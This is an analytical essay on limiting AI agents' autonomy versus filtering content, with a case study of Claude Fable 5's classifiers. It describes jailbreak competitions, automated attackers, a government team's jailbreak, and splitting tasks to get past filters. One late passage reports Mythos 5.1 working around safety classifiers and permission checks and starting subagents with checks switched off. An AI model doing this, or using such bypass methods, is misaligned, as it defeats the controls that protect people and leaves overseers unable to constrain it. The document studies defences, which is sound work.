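# Limiting autonomy rather than content as a safeguard for deployed AI

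## Two ways to limit what a deployed AI system can do

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards to stop people from using the models to do serious harm. The most familiar safeguards limit content. The provider checks what a request or an answer is about and blocks it if the subject is too dangerous. A provider can also limit autonomy, the amount of work a system can do without a person attending to it, by capping how many copies run at once and how long they run, and by restricting which other programs they may operate. A provider can use both approaches, but they hinder different people, and it is not obvious which does more to keep dangerous help from a determined user.

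The choice between limiting autonomy and limiting content matters more now that AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, describes widely used systems that produce software, conduct business and carry out everyday personal tasks with little supervision.

### How an agent works

An *agent* is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* sets a looser test, under which an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and use that input to take actions that may affect the environment.

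The language model inside an agent only produces text. Other software, called a *scaffold* or harness, turns that text into action. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) explains how the two work together in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the goal, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a next step, such as a request to open a web page. The scaffold converts that text into a command, runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gets stuck or hits a limit.

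One of the tools may be another agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that passes a medical question to an agent with specialised medical knowledge. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts and directs. A lead agent can start many subagents at once, divide a job among them and combine the results, so a single instruction from one person can start many loops.

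Until recently, limiting long loops achieved little because agents rarely completed them. At a workshop in 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Small chances of error build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of completing 500 steps is below 1 per cent. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of completing 500 steps rises to about 61 per cent. If the provider stops every agent after 100 steps, neither agent can finish a 500-step job. The cap therefore reduces the less reliable agent's chance of success from below 1 per cent to zero, and the more reliable agent's from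 about 61 per cent to zero. Real agents can repair some of their errors, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why autonomy limits remove more capability as models improve.

### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can act at four points: in training, on requests and answers, on tool calls and on accounts.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. This steers the model away from dangerous answers without deleting the knowledge behind them, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections*, a paper on how companies can restrict a model after its release.

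A provider can apply a *content filter* to the requests and answers that pass through its servers, blocking or rerouting them based on their subject. The filter is often a *classifier*, a separate AI model that labels text as permitted or restricted. The provider can refuse a flagged request or use a *fallback*, which sends the request to a weaker model. Anthropic uses a fallback with the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5.

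The scaffold can block any tool call the model writes. Security engineers follow a rule of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the permissions its current task needs, and the same rule applies to agents.

The remaining controls apply to accounts. The provider can ban a customer, ask for proof of identity or limit requests per hour. It can also offer only some customers, such as vetted security teams, an *access tier*, a version of the product with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has such tiers.

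An *autonomy limit* restricts how many agents can run in parallel, how long they can work unattended or which tools they can use. Length can be measured in hours, steps or tokens, which are the word fragments a model processes. A cap on the tokens a model may process in one attempt is called a *token budget*. Limits on number and length apply regardless of subject matter, so an agent that reconciles invoices stops at the same point as one that looks for software flaws. Tool permissions are a little more selective, since some tools serve some purposes better than others.

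All of these measures applied after training depend on the model staying on the provider's servers. Anyone can run a copy of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters are public, without the developer's filters or caps. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable on them.

### Who runs the loop

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties. The model developer trains the model, the system deployer builds and operates the system around it, and the user gives the system a goal. A company may fill several of these roles or share one with other companies. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI supplies the model and connects it to tools, another firm builds the app, and the two share the role of deployer.

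Autonomy limits depend heavily on whether the provider or the customer runs the scaffold. If the provider runs it, the provider starts every agent and can count them. If customers run their own, the provider receives separate requests and has to infer which belong to the same agent or project.

| Safeguard | Provider runs the loop | Customer runs the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Applies to every request and answer, and to tool results | Applies to every request and answer that reaches the provider |
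| Cap on parallel agents | Provider counts agents and refuses to start more | Provider can cap simultaneous requests from an account, but not agents as such |
| Cap on length | Provider ends the run | Provider can limit the size or rate of requests; the customer's software determines when a run ends |
| Tool permissions | Provider's scaffold refuses the call | Provider can influence what the model writes; the customer's computers carry it out |

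A content filter therefore loses less of its effect than an autonomy limit when the loop moves to the customer's side. The provider can still limit autonomy indirectly, as O'Brien and colleagues show with a hypothetical case. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. The old cap had forced home-made agents to stop several minutes into each hour, but now they become usable and start-ups begin to sell them. Journalists then discover that political opponents of a small nation's government are using such agents to try to destabilise it. Other agents turn out to be collecting trade secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the hourly cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions.

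Fiction can illustrate how a general limit on requests can act as an autonomy limit on loops that the provider does not run, but it can't establish how well such a cap would work. The limit is blunt, because a thousand requests in an hour may come from one busy agent or from a thousand people who each ask a short question through the same company's app. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider can identify paying customers fairly easily, but needs identity checks and data-sharing further down the chain to identify the people who use a customer's app. Without these, the provider can cap requests only by account, even when many people share one.

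### One missing fact, or weeks of skilled work

A malicious user might have the skill, time and materials for a harmful project but lack a single dangerous fact. Another might be able to find every fact without help but have nobody to do the weeks of skilled work the project needs.

A user who lacks a particular fact needs only one answer. A single agent can produce it in a few seconds, perhaps without tools, so an autonomy limit that leaves the product usable will hardly get in the way. A content filter will block the exchange if it recognises the question or the answer, but it has to succeed every time, because one failure gives the user everything they wanted.

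Limits on autonomy can, however, slow down a person who needs labour. Suppose a project takes 400 hours of agent work, equal to ten working weeks for one person. If the work divides evenly, 40 agents finish it in ten hours. If the provider allows only one agent, it takes 400 hours, or nearly 17 days without a break. If the provider also stops the agent every hour until somebody restarts it, the user has to come back about 400 times. The project is still possible, but it takes weeks of constant attention instead of one night, and the provider has much longer to notice it. A content filter may help little if each step, taken alone, resembles ordinary programming or office work.

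A cap on the number of agents also still restricts someone who partly evades it. A user who doubles their allowance gets at most twice the labour, which is less than they would have had without a cap, whereas a user who gets past a content filter once keeps the information for good.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider output filters especially suited to stopping the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs, and limits on frequency suited to reducing the scale of an incident, for instance by slowing the production of misinformation. Toner and colleagues make the economic argument that cheap agent labour makes it feasible to expand operations, such as scams, that wages or a shortage of workers used to keep small.

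Most real projects will fall somewhere between the two. A long job may need restricted knowledge at a few points, and a filter can interrupt it there. Some work also doesn't divide evenly among agents. If a quarter of the 400 hours has to happen in strict order, 40 agents need 100 hours for that part and 7.5 for the rest. They finish less than four times as fast as one agent, rather than 40 times as fast, so a cap on their number slows the user down correspondingly less. A limit on the length of each run would matter more for such work.

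### From accidents to misuse

The early proposals for autonomy limits were meant to prevent accidents at least as much as crime. Shavit and colleagues, writing when GPT-4 was current, suggested that deployers require a person's approval for consequential actions, such as a large and irreversible payment, and block some actions entirely, such as control of weapons. To keep agents from running longer than intended, they proposed that an agent periodically "time out" until a human has reviewed its work and authorised it to continue. They acknowledged that people who must approve many actions in a short time stop considering each one properly. Hard-coded restrictions, they noted, may also become less effective as agents become more capable. For example, an agent with permission to send email could persuade somebody outside the system to take an action that its deployer had blocked.

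O'Brien and colleagues focus more on misuse. Their table groups restrictions into five families, from bans on particular users to complete shutdown, and does not separate limits on content from limits on autonomy. Output filtering and limits on an agent's ability to set itself new sub-goals both count as restrictions on capabilities, while caps on prompts are limits on frequency and limits on tools are restrictions on use. They recommend combining these measures to suit the threat and do not rank them. A second invented case illustrates the risk they see in relying on filters. Outsiders use a leaked rival model to develop ways past a company's filters faster than the company can repair them, and the company withdraws its product from the market.

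Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from a model's capabilities. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent does most of the planning and the work. At the two highest levels, the user is an *approver* and then an *observer*. They show how a developer could build an imaginary research assistant at different levels without changing its model or tools.

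"Autonomy" is sometimes defined more narrowly than usual, as independence from the user, with access to tools classed separately as "agency". An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for advice has more agency and less autonomy. The distinction is useful because a provider can restrict either one without changing the other. In the broader sense of the term, restricting either one is an autonomy limit.

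Time-outs and levels of this sort are less effective against misuse because they rely on the user to check the agent. That is sensible when the user wants the agent to behave well. But a malicious user will approve every step, so requiring approval protects other people only to the extent that it takes up the user's time. Caps that the provider enforces do not depend on the user's good will.

### Long sequences of actions, and the EU Code of Practice

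Gardhouse and colleagues argue that content filters, refusals and robustness tests work best when misuse takes the form of a single harmful request, such as asking a chatbot how to make an illegal weapon. These safeguards are far less effective when harm emerges from a long sequence of actions, the use of several tools or coordination between agents.

The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with an example rather than measurements, and the example concerns a different danger, in which the user is the victim. An attacker has hijacked an agent that gives advice on money or health. Each of its answers looks helpful, but over time it steers the user's beliefs and choices. The same logic should apply to a user who obtains harmful labour in innocent-looking pieces, but evidence is needed to show how strongly. Defenders of filters could also reply that a provider need not judge each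 message alone. Shavit and colleagues discuss a second AI system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions as it works, which could in principle recognise a pattern across many steps. They warn that this may double the cost of running the model, and that an input that corrupts the agent may also corrupt the monitor.

Gardhouse and colleagues regard controls on access as somewhat more promising. A provider can release a powerful model to a few customers and give more customers access as evidence of safe use accumulates. But these controls don't let the provider influence how customers with access build the model into agents, which is the same problem that customer-run loops pose.

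European rules touch on both approaches. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The part on severe risks, available in English as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be only about five to fifteen such providers. Signatories commit to identifying severe risks, including large-scale cyber-attacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and to proceeding only if the risks are acceptable.

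The code treats autonomy as a prominent source of risk and requires signatories to consider a model's access to tools, the possibility of running it in parallel and its degree of autonomy. Its examples of safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and staged access, but no cap on parallel agents, running time or tools. Gardhouse and colleagues paraphrase the code's safeguards as including limits on the actions that systems can take. The code does not say this explicitly, but the reading is fair because the list is open-ended and closes with "other emerging safety mitigations". Providers may choose autonomy limits under the code, but the list does not require them to.

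The requirements for testing come closer to doing so. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, for example by varying the scaffold, tools, rate limits and computing power. They must also examine whether safeguards work as planned and whether people have bypassed them. Changes that can oblige a provider to update its risk report include giving the model access to more tools and increasing the computing power it uses while it runs. A provider that loosens an autonomy limit may therefore have to repeat its risk assessment before customers get the change. The EU's AI Office can now enforce these duties. It gained powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

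### Five questions for comparing safeguards

Product launches, laboratory tests and real attacks do not produce evidence of the same kind. Five questions make them easier to compare:

1. What did the provider limit?
2. Who enforced the limit?
3. How much harmful capability did it remove?
4. How hard was it to get round?
5. What did it cost legitimate users?

It is often unclear exactly what a provider limited, because one product may combine filters, caps and identity checks, and it can be hard to credit the result to any one of them. How a limit is enforced depends on whether the provider or the customer runs the loop. A limit built into the provider's own scaffold is enforced differently from one written in the terms of service, even if both have the same wording.

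*Uplift* is the harm a person can do with a model beyond what they could do with other available means. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it by dividing the performance of people with the model by the performance of people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. They also recommend testing the model alone to find out whether the person contributes anything.

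Uplift is the ratio of what someone can do with AI to what they can do without it. For a user who cannot proceed without a missing fact, uplift is infinite, and a filter that holds removes all of it. A user who lacks labour might complete two jobs a week alone and 40 with agents, an uplift of 20, which a cap of six jobs a week would reduce to 3. The clearest way to compare safeguards would be to give similar people the same tasks under a filter, under a cap and under neither. Researchers cannot ethically do this with the most dangerous tasks, so they use substitutes. For hacking, they usually use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for testing skills in attack and defence. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on a substitute does not always predict performance on the real task. They add that scaffolds, tools and extra computing power can each raise uplift, so a test that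 leaves them out may make a model look safer than it is.

The worst outcome for a content filter is a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets a model past its safeguards on nearly any request in a restricted area, so that a person no longer has to defeat the filter question by question. The seriousness of getting around an autonomy limit depends on how much additional work a person can obtain and how much money, time and risk of discovery that involves.

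The two kinds of limit also burden different people. A filter on biology mostly inconveniences biologists, including those who work on vaccines. A cap on running time or the number of agents also affects people in other fields, such as an accountant with a long job to run, and it removes part of what makes agents worth paying for. Shavit and colleagues accept that providers must weigh the safety gained from such limits against the loss of usefulness. Tightening a limit also disrupts customers who have built a service on the old allowance. For this reason, the company in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case of the hourly cap exempts emergency services and energy firms.

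## How Claude Fable 5 is restricted by content classifiers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with new classifiers that watch for dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those classifiers lifted and was available only to vetted partners, at first the defenders of important software in Project Glasswing. In April Anthropic had kept a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient at that time, yet released a public version less than three months later.

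None of Fable 5's new safeguards caps the number of agents, their running time or their tools. Anthropic says in its launch post that the model can work unattended for longer than any earlier Claude model, and that its lead over them grows as tasks get longer and more complex. The payments company Stripe reported that the model made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months. Fable 5 is therefore the clearest public test of how much content filtering can do without autonomy limits.

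### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a cyber filter with two stages. First, a *probe* screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model, which uses the conversation and the probe's output to determine whether to block it. This presumably saves money, since the slower check runs only on traffic the probe flags.

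To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges about hacking, added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most, and used automated attackers to generate more. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because it believed these make widespread abuse possible.

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted into this fallback. In both cases, Anthropic flags requests on its own servers, even when a customer runs the agent's loop.

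Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Another covers the development of frontier AI, such as the design of specialised chips, because Anthropic worries about speeding up developers who have weaker safeguards. An older classifier still blocks a narrow set of requests about chemical and biological weapons.

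Classifiers don't catch everything, so Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the model through other companies' platforms. One purpose is to find attacks that are spread across many requests. Anthropic promises to use the data only for safety, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases.

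Because of the fallback, even a perfect filter leaves the user with access to Opus 4.8, which has its own, weaker cyber safeguards. The new filter therefore prevents only the difference in harm between the two models, which varies greatly by task. The system card has results for both models on four hacking tests, with Mythos 5 running without safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
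| Attempts that produced a working attack on a flaw in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10.0 |
| Share of the steps completed towards attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Open-source targets in which the model found a way to cause a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 1.3 |
| Known flaws that the model reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 1.1 |

The filter has the largest effect on tasks where the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack. It has very little effect where the model only has to reproduce a known flaw, because Opus 4.8 does that nearly as well. These ratios compare two models working alone, so they are only a rough substitute for the human comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

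### Classifiers that judge conduct

The classifiers against hacking cover the writing of *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw, and whole activities such as surveying a network, finding a weakness, breaking in and spreading from the first computer to others (*lateral movement*). Anthropic chose this wider coverage over a filter that looks only for forbidden subjects, such as requests for ransomware, because models of this class are good at carrying out several parts of an attack in sequence, and many of the commands involved are ones that ordinary administrators type every day.

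"Content filter" is a slightly misleading name, because a classifier can only recognise lateral movement by following what an agent does over several steps. Testers at the security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying and failing to obtain ransomware. They told Anthropic that the classifiers reacted not just to risky keywords but to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together. That is close to the monitoring model that Shavit and colleagues discussed. But the classifiers don't limit how many agents can do permitted work.

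The model's training also helps. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5, with no classifiers running, declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones amounted to together.

The evidence from Fable 5 only partly supports Gardhouse and colleagues' view that filters are weak against long sequences of actions, because a long job also gives a filter more chances to detect a problem. Suppose a disguised request gets past the classifiers 95 per cent of the time. Someone who needs one answer will probably get it on the first attempt, but an agent that needs 100 such steps has only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of finishing without a block. The real odds are better for the attacker, who can try again after a block and may need only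 a few steps that look suspicious. Still, the results of the attacks on Fable 5 fit this pattern fairly well.

### Attacks on the cyber filter

In the simplest test, Anthropic ran Fable 5 through its hacking evaluations with no one trying to evade the safeguards, in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of rerouting them. It reports that the model made no progress, which shows that the classifiers recognise hacking when nobody disguises it. On the benchmark built around Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but took an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300 to do so.

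The best-known result comes from a bug bounty, a competition that rewards anyone who finds a way past the safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic reports over 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. This is less impressive given the details in Anthropic's system card. Those hours come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, and the model under attack was Opus 4.8, fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, an average of one every 36 seconds, so many must have been quick tries. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single task among the simpler ones in the set.

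A smaller private competition did target Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic also cautions that participants could not automate their attacks at scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and that the private competition was short.

An automated test removed some of those handicaps. Anthropic took a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training and had it try to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could rewind or start again whenever it was blocked. It succeeded on 73 per cent of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with its usual safeguards, 57 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent against Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so failures mostly reflect refusals or blocks rather than a lack of skill. Anthropic regards the remaining 5 per cent as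 a minor weakness because the tasks were mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. By launch, it had seen no success on more realistic tasks in its production system.

The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff attacked the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to take several harmful steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working on that when Fable 5 went on sale. The institute warned that it had to adapt its methods to a new setting in a short time, so the time its attacks took doesn't indicate how Fable 5 compares with other models.

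Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. They did so on complete long tasks, at least until the launch, but not on single answers. Other testers had less success. The firm Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an attack to the launch version of the safeguards, again running on Opus 4.8. The attack worked on a flaw in Firefox but was not universal. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. Publicly known techniques therefore seem to be of little use, while a skilled team with a new one can make some progress within a day.

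The classifiers gave less protection against a skilled attacker who wanted an answer than against one who wanted a long job done, which is the reverse of what one might expect. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. That aim is sensible for hacking, where much of the damage comes from scale, but it is less reassuring in a field where a few answers might be enough to do harm.

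### Why biology is filtered so broadly

Biology might be such a field, and the attacks described so far targeted only the cyber filter. For earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it reroutes most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says it does this because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and because models have become better at completing real scientific work.

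The Anthropic system card sets out two thresholds behind this decision. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the experts whose scarcity now holds back projects to make new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 falls short of this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

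Two results from the launch suggest different answers to how much of the danger lies in what the model knows and how much in the work it can do alone. In the first, Mythos 5 used specialised software, without human help, to design proteins as possible starting points for drugs. Anthropic reports that it matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose where on the target a protein should attach, selected and ran the design programs, and recovered when something failed. It produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. An autonomy limit could plausibly have weakened this result, either by denying the model its design programs or by making it wait for a scientist to review each stage.

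The second result concerns the outer shell of the adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants, and models had to predict which would assemble into a working shell. They could submit their predictions only once and got no feedback. In the most relevant version of the test, they had no specialised protein software and no data to learn from. Mythos 5 still beat the reference method, a standard use of an AI model trained on protein sequences. This suggests that limiting a model's tools would do little to restrict this sort of expertise.

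The shell test is weaker evidence for Anthropic's filter than the launch post implies. Every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards also beat the reference method, including Opus 4.8, which receives the rerouted requests. Mythos 5 stood out mainly when the researchers supplied potentially misleading data, which worsened the older models' results but left Mythos 5's steady. The test also doesn't prove that a short exchange is enough, because each model could use its computing tools for up to 24 hours.

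More time may well have helped in another test, in which models studied measurements of RNA sequences and designed better ones. In the standard version, they had two hours of computing time and one million tokens. In the extended version, they had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5 improved on nearly every measure and had the strongest results of any model. But Anthropic changed the time, token budget and information together, so nobody can tell how much the extra time contributed.

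The best argument for filtering knowledge comes from a planning exercise with human teams. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that independent experts estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. People were working throughout, so a rule against leaving agents unattended would hardly have slowed them. The number of teams was tiny, and when Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and the next version of the model, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

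None of this shows that Mythos 5 can guide someone all the way to a biological weapon. In a separate trial with five teams, every plan for a catastrophic attack had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model's output contained invented data and overly optimistic assessments of its own designs, which take expertise to catch. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing its parameters, and neither a filter nor an autonomy limit would help in that case.

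### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government effectively forced both models off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that new export controls required the company to block foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended access for everyone.

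The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the findings with other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight that it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak worked but gave attackers almost no help they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, because its product had been withdrawn, but it did name the models it tested.

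Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a clearly harmful one has to get past a wide buffer, which it calls a *safety margin*. It argues that most jailbreaks reach only into this buffer, and it considers Amazon's finding one of these. It distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful ability, and from universal ones. Anthropic began to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily other people could find it.

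The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The fix took less than three weeks, but a single report had been enough to interrupt the service. A provider that relies on a filter may have to respond to every visible breach, even those that give an attacker nothing new.

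### False positives and their cost to defenders

Anthropic acknowledged that the repair, a new classifier, flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. The safety margin was already much wider than in any previous launch.

At launch, Anthropic said that less than 5 per cent of sessions triggered the fallback, on average. This low average doesn't show how unevenly the restrictions affect users. If biologists and security engineers accounted for 3 per cent of sessions and every one of these triggered the fallback, the overall figure could still be under 5 per cent. Users soon posted examples of the fallback online, and *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, called the filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating.

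The classifiers particularly hinder security work because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, has complained that restrictions on models slow incident response, the work of containing an attack under way. The fallback to Opus 4.8 helps, since it still answers many of the rerouted questions. But defenders who need the stronger model must first pass a vetting process, which is hard to complete during an emergency.

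When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it began letting any user ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which people write and read programs, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that version. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. It reasons that defenders normally have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the binaries. Anthropic accepts that this will also block people who examine binaries for good reasons.

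Anthropic also made the filter less likely to interrupt people who are writing secure code, fixing known flaws or responding to incidents. To check the effect, the company sampled real security-related sessions from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that Anthropic had released in the meantime.

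The classifiers still hinder some people whose work has nothing to do with security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programming blog, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical parameters, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. A cap on running time would probably hinder these users more, because Fable's advantage over cheaper models is greatest on long, complex jobs.

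### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The looser rules do not seem to have made the filter easier to break. In a revised version of the 400-turn automated test, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by dividing the work into small tasks, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced these exploits unaided, though it does not report testing this. Gray Swan's automated attacker put 200 harmful or ambiguous questions to Fable 5.1 and got useful information on two, both ambiguous.

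Meanwhile, the gap in cyber capability between the best model and the next-best was narrowing. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a working attack in 52.4 per cent of attempts with safeguards off, against 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 a few months earlier. Mythos 5.1 reached 98 per cent, less than twice the score of Opus 5. Anthropic still sends flagged cyber requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, so those requests go to a much less capable model. But Opus 5 is also sold to the public, with a cyber filter that triggers less readily. A strict filter on the best model prevents less additional harm once the next-best model can do much of the same work, unless the provider guards that model equally well.

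The system card for 5.1 also includes evidence that limits on autonomy, such as restrictions on tools, can fail even when nobody is attacking them. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started subagents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

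Anthropic has made long-running agents cheaper and faster rather than restricting them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 came with a 75 per cent cut in the price of rereading material the model has already processed, which should lower the cost of long runs. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces further price cuts and an optional mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. The model still comes in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through expanded vetting programmes.

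The case for filtering biology has not weakened with the newer model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from new planning exercises in the 5.2 system card. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 participants, 13 thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the higher biological threshold, but doubts that this kind of testing would give warning before a model crosses it.

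## UK tests of how far token budgets limit AI hacking

Fable 5 has content filters but no limit on how long it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff found a way past part of Fable 5's cyber filter before the launch, has published evidence on the opposite arrangement, in which a token budget, rather than a filter, stops the agent. AISI was measuring how well AI models can hack, not testing a safeguard, and it found that their performance depends heavily on how many tokens they may use.

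### What a capability test can reveal about a cap

Testers have to stop an agent eventually, because every run costs money and a stuck agent may carry on indefinitely. They therefore set a token budget or cap the number of *turns*, the rounds in which the model writes a step and receives the result. If a model succeeds more often with a larger budget, tests with a smaller one understate its skill, and a provider that held customers to the smaller budget would make the model succeed less often for them. Testers and providers can both use a curve of success against budget to measure this difference.

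The inference has limits. The agents worked alone, whereas a criminal could help an agent that got stuck. Nobody in the tests was trying to get round the budget, so the results are evidence of how much capability a cap removes, but not of how hard it is to evade. AISI also let the agents run up to a high limit and recorded when each one succeeded, so the curve's score at 2 million tokens is the share of these long runs that had succeeded by then. An agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might use them more efficiently, and a real cap would then remove less capability than the curve suggests.

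### Success and the logarithm of the budget

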